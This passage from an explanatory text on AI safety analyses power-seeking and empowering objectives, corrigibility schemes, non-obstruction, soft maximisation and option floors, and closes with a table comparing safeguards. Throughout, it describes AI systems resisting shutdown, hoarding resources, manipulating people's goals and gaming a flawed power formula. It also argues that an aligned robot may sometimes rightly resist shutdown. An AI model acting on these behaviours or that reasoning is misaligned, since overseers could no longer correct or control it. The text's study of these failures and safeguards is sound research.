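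Deferring to a person is not always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related result by Milli and colleagues that when people make mistakes, a robot that acts on a good model of what they want can serve them better than one that follows their instructions literally. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Garber and colleagues found cases where an aligned robot resists shutdown even by a sensible person, because one of them knows something the other doesn't.

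None of this gives a power-seeker a reason to defer, because the person's wishes don't affect its score. Some kinds of uncertainty could even make an ordinary agent seek more power. Turner's thesis includes a game in which a person tells the AI its goal only after it has started to act. The AI does best by maximising its average performance over the goals it might be given. POWER measures the same average, so the AI has a reason to keep its own options open.

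A goal-agnostic assistant also gives up this reason to defer. It scores every action by a fixed list of goals, so it learns nothing about how good its plan is when someone reaches for the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot in their game never strictly gains by waiting if the person's decision doesn't depend on how good the plan is. Heitzig and Potham's model of the pause and destroy buttons meets this condition.

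The assistant could still be uncertain about facts. If the values of 4 and −6 above were changes in the person's options, and people pressed the switch whenever their options were about to fall, the assistant would have the same reason to wait. But people often switch a machine off because they dislike what it is doing, so a press of the switch is poor evidence about how many options they have.

In Heitzig and Potham's compromise, the robot weights goals by what it learns about a person. The designer would choose how fast the robot learns and forgets, which would place it somewhere between a purely empowering agent and an ordinary assistant.

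Suppose there are nine goals: being in each of the eight rooms, and having the robot off. With the robot on, the person can enter all eight rooms, and with it off only two. A robot that gives the goals fixed, equal weights ignores the switch, since staying on allows eight goals and going off allows only three. Let q be the robot's weight on "robot off", with the rest divided equally among the rooms. The robot obeys if q + (1 − q)/4 is greater than 1 − q, so q must be above 3/7, or about 43%. If q starts at 1/9, the equal weighting, and each press moves it a fifth of the way to 1, the robot obeys the second press. If each press moves q only a tenth of the way, the robot obeys the fifth.

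A robot that learns this way would also stop delaying someone who repeatedly asks for the same room. But it would regain the motive to change what people want, and it would have to infer their goals reliably. Inferring goals reliably looks more practical than it once did. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero, a system that helps people in Minecraft, a building game, while considering more than 10^400 possible goals.

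### Making the robot correctable

*Corrigibility* is an AI agent's willingness to be corrected, paused or shut down by the people responsible for it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) presents a method meant to add corrigibility to an agent's existing goals. An agent normally resists a change of goal because that would make its present goal harder to achieve. Hudson's method scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected every update. The paper's 2026 conference summary reports that in tests on navigation puzzles and with language models writing code, the systems accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when nobody made any changes.

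Scoring each robot as if it stays on should work for both objectives. A robot that maximises its own options would get the same score whether or not its switch worked. The assistant would count the 100 goals that people can attain with its help, not the 90 they could attain after destroying it, so it would gain nothing by disabling the button. Other failures would remain. Both robots would still collect tools, because tools serve the original goal when no update happens.

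*The Veto Variable* describes another approach, by Thornley, which gives an agent no preference between longer and shorter runs. A power-seeker of this kind would prefer ten steps with 3 bits to ten steps with 2 bits but have no preference between ten steps and a hundred, so it would have no reason to resist shutdown to make its run longer. This also works for the assistant, but it doesn't stop the assistant from keeping a person out of a room, because the run is just as long either way.

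Alex Turner has proposed a standard called *non-obstruction*, which concerns what people can achieve and not how the robot behaves when they try to correct it. An AI meets this standard for a set of goals G if

V_g(on) ≥ V_g(off) for every goal g in G

V_g(on) is how well a person pursuing g would do with the AI on, and V_g(off) is how well they would do if nobody had turned it on. The robot that adds rooms three to eight but removes rooms one and two fails, because someone who wants room one would have been better off without the robot.

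Non-obstruction also rules out some manipulation that doesn't reduce a person's options. Suppose a person can already enter any of eight rooms, and a robot persuades them to enter room six, whichever room they originally wanted. Ordinary empowerment is still 3 bits, but the robot obstructs seven of the eight possible goals.

Non-obstruction doesn't limit how much power a robot has. The robot that gives a person 15 switches and keeps 35 doesn't obstruct them if they would otherwise have had none. A power-seeker would also meet the standard if it collected things nobody needed and left people alone. An AI could even meet it for most goals while refusing any correction. Turner still thinks designers should want to be able to correct an AI, because they can't easily check in advance whether it will obstruct people. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse non-obstruction formally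 and define a version of corrigibility called *shutdown instructability*. They show that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves people's autonomy and prevents harm to the user.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility an AI's overriding objective. The AI would empower certain people, its *principals*, to guide, correct and control it. Harms wants this to be the AI's only goal because other goals could give it reasons to resist correction. The proposal replaces a power-seeking AI's objective instead of restraining the AI. The resulting AI is closer to an empowering assistant, but its objective concerns its principals' power over it more than a person's options in general.

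Harms has also proposed a formula for a principal's power. Choose two sets of values at random, v and v′, from a fixed distribution. The person *acts* according to v, but everything else about them, such as their facial expression, reflects v′. Then

power = E[ v(outcome) when the person acts on v ] − E[ v(outcome) when the person acts on v′ ]

Harms's measure distinguishes people who control the robot from people whom it merely satisfies. Suppose the person wants one of eight rooms, which is worth 1 to them, and the others are worth 0. If the robot opens the door they ask for, the first average is 1 and the second is 1/8, because v and v′ sometimes agree by chance, so their power is 7/8. If the robot ignores what they ask for and reads their wishes from their face, both averages are 1/8 and their power is 0, even though in real life they would always get the room they wanted. Goal-attainment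 power would be 3 bits in both cases if the model of the person's behaviour included facial expressions.

The measure still rewards gathering resources. If the robot can open only k of the eight rooms, the person's power is 7k/64, so it increases with what the robot can do.

To discourage manipulation, Harms compares each plan with the AI doing nothing, and multiplies the gain in people's power by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar their values are in the two cases. A plan that adds 0.5 to someone's power but has a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.3, so the AI would prefer a plan that adds 0.35 and doesn't change their values. The fixed distribution also means that the AI can't raise its score by making people's values more varied, as an assistant that maximises effective empowerment might. But the multiplier penalises changes people would welcome, such as those that come from studying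 philosophy, and it could stop the AI from protecting people against manipulation by someone else.

Harms later found a worse problem in the formula for power. When the person acts on v′, their request always matches their face, and the formula subtracts the value of the result. A robot can therefore score highly by making that result terrible. Suppose it opens the requested door when the request and the face disagree, and causes an outcome worth −100 when they agree. The first average is 7/8 − 100/8, or about −11.6, and the second is −100, so the person's measured power is about 88 instead of 7/8. People usually ask for what they want, so the robot would nearly always cause the terrible outcome. Harms now advises discarding the formula but still supports corrigibility as a target.

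Even a sound formula would protect only the principals, and bystanders would depend on the principals' good intentions. The overview *0. CAST* warns that a corrigible AI is still very vulnerable to misuse, and that the most capable systems should answer only to wise representatives.

### Not always taking the best-scoring action

Heitzig and Potham's main protection against a flawed measure is soft maximisation, which applies to people's power over the long run. At step t they calculate

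L(s_t) = −log₂ E[ ( Σ γ_r^(u−t) × 2^(−η × P(s_u)) )^ρ ]

P is everyone's total power, the sum runs over steps u from t onwards, and γ_r is the robot's discount rate. The parameter η makes the robot avoid periods of low power, and ρ makes it avoid uncertainty. With both set to 1 and γ_r at 0.99, a steady total of 2 bits gives an L of −4.64, and a steady 3 bits gives −3.64. A fifty-fifty gamble between 1 bit forever and 3 bits forever gives −4.97, so the robot prefers a guaranteed 2 bits.

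Each action then gets a score Q(s, a) = −log₂ E[ 2^(−L(s′)) ], where s′ is the next state, and the robot chooses it with a probability proportional to

2^(β × Q(s, a))

Each bit by which one action outscores another multiplies the odds that the robot chooses it over the other by 2^β. A 1-bit advantage gives odds of 2 to 1 at β = 1 and 32 to 1 at β = 5. At β = 0 the robot chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action.

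Heitzig and Potham set β to balance two risks. The robot more often takes actions that it correctly expects to disempower people when β is low, and more often takes actions that only seem to empower them, because its model is wrong or the measure leaves something out, when β is high.

In the earlier example of a hundred equally good actions with random errors in the robot's estimates, soft maximisation at β = 1 cuts the average overestimate from 1.25 bits to about 0.17. But if one of the hundred actions is 1 bit better and the robot estimates this correctly, it picks that action only 2% of the time at β = 1, compared with 24% at β = 5 and about 91% at β = 10. The right β therefore depends on how many actions there are as well as on how good the estimates are.

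Rare mistakes also add up. If an action is 10 bits worse than the only alternative, a robot with β = 1 has about a 0.1% chance of taking it at each step and a 62% chance of taking it at least once in 1,000 steps. At β = 2, the chance over 1,000 steps is about 0.1%. A designer might do better to remove catastrophic actions altogether than to rely on β.

Heitzig and Potham argue that their formula keeps the robot equally careful about the distant future, because a delay lowers all the scores by the same amount. This holds if the delay makes every goal less attainable by the same factor, but not if the robot also counts the power people have during the delay. At β = 5, the odds that the robot chooses 3 bits of power for people over 2 are 32 to 1 if the choice takes effect immediately, but only about 2.7 to 1 if it takes effect after 100 steps during which people have 2 bits.

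A power-seeker can follow the same rule, using its own options in place of people's, but the rule then protects people less. In the corridor, keeping the key gives the robot 2 bits more than handing it over. If these bits are the scores, a power-seeker with β = 1 keeps the key 80% of the time at each step, while an assistant that counts the person's rooms hands it over 80% of the time. Random choice limits the damage when a good objective is slightly wrong, but when the objective itself is the problem, the robot still chooses the wrong action most of the time.

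Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also applies to robots that use soft maximisation. If β is above 0, swapping the scores of two outcomes also swaps how likely the robot is to choose them. Soft maximisation is therefore retargetable in their sense, and the robot still tends towards larger sets of options, though less strongly when β is lower.

### A floor instead of a target

The last possibility is to stop rewarding the robot for raising people's options and only forbid it to lower them. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could help its current principal by learning what that person wants, but take only actions that satisfy

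E[ 2^(−L(s′)) ] ≤ 2^(−η × P(s)) / (1 − γ_r)

This condition says that people's expected long-term power must be at least as good as keeping its present level forever.

A robot that only has to keep a person's empowerment above a floor has no reason to raise it further by keeping them in the corridor, taking the labels off doors to make their choices less predictable, or collecting tools so that it can obey more commands. But its other goal may still give it a reason to do some of these things. The robot also no longer unlocks doors for someone whose wishes it hasn't learned, which was the main practical advantage of a goal-agnostic assistant.

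Taken literally, the condition can be impossible to meet, as Heitzig and Potham acknowledge about such constraints in general. Suppose one person has eight open rooms, nobody can leave a room after entering it, and η and ρ are 1. With γ_r at 0.99, the right-hand side is 12.5. If the person enters a room, their power falls to 0 bits and the left-hand side is 100. If the doors are blocked forever, the person has only the corridor, and the left-hand side is again 100. Letting them in later gives a value between 12.5 and 100, so no action meets the condition.

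The baseline that Turner and colleagues use would solve this. The robot would only have to avoid leaving people with less power than they would have if it did nothing for one step, so doing nothing would always be allowed. The robot could then let the person choose.

This version lets losses accumulate if the designer allows small ones, which is hard to avoid when a robot sometimes has to pass through a doorway. A permitted loss of 0.01 bits per step adds up to 3 bits after 300 steps, enough to reduce eight rooms to one. The robot would never break the rule, because each step's loss is measured from where the previous step ended. Adding a second minimum, set at some earlier level of power, would catch the accumulated loss, but it might also count losses that people chose for themselves.

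Krakovna and colleagues object to strict constraints because they allow no exceptions. A robot that must always be able to return to its starting state can never make an omelette, whatever the reward, because that means breaking eggs. A penalty lets a large enough benefit outweigh the loss, but it also lets the robot trade away someone's last option if it can gain enough elsewhere. A strict constraint is therefore better for protecting options that nobody should be able to trade away, while a penalty works for the rest.

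With a power-seeking robot, a floor protects only what people already have. If the robot starts with all eight keys in the earlier example, it can keep them, because the person loses nothing compared with the robot doing nothing. But it is not allowed to lock a door that is already open. A floor on the total lets the robot disable its own off switch if it makes up for the lost option by unlocking a door, but a separate floor for each option, including the option to turn the robot off, does not.

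In the table, "both" means a safeguard works against a failure in both power-seekers and empowering assistants, and a dash means it does little against that failure in either. The penalties and floors apply to each person and each option separately, and they compare each step with doing nothing. The corrigibility row describes an AI whose only goal is corrigibility, which replaces both objectives.

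| Safeguard | Hoarding resources | Resisting shutdown | Manipulation | Lock-in | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for increases in the robot's own options | Both, if large enough | Both, if large enough | — | — | — |
| Penalty for decreases in people's options | — | — | — | Both, if large enough | Both, if it covers bystanders |
| Cap on the robot's own options | Both | — | — | — | — |
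| Uncertainty about people's goals | — | Assistant, while it stays uncertain | Can make it worse | Assistant, by letting people commit | — |
| Hudson's transformation | — | Both | — | — | — |
| Corrigibility as the only goal | — | Yes | Intended, but without a sound formula | Yes, if principals correct it in time | — |
| Soft maximisation | Weakly, both | Weakly, both | Weakly, both | Weakly, both | Weakly, both |
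| Floor under people's options | Assistant, unless its other goal needs resources | Both, if the off switch has its own floor | Assistant, unless its other goal rewards it | Both, except for slow losses | Both, if it covers bystanders |
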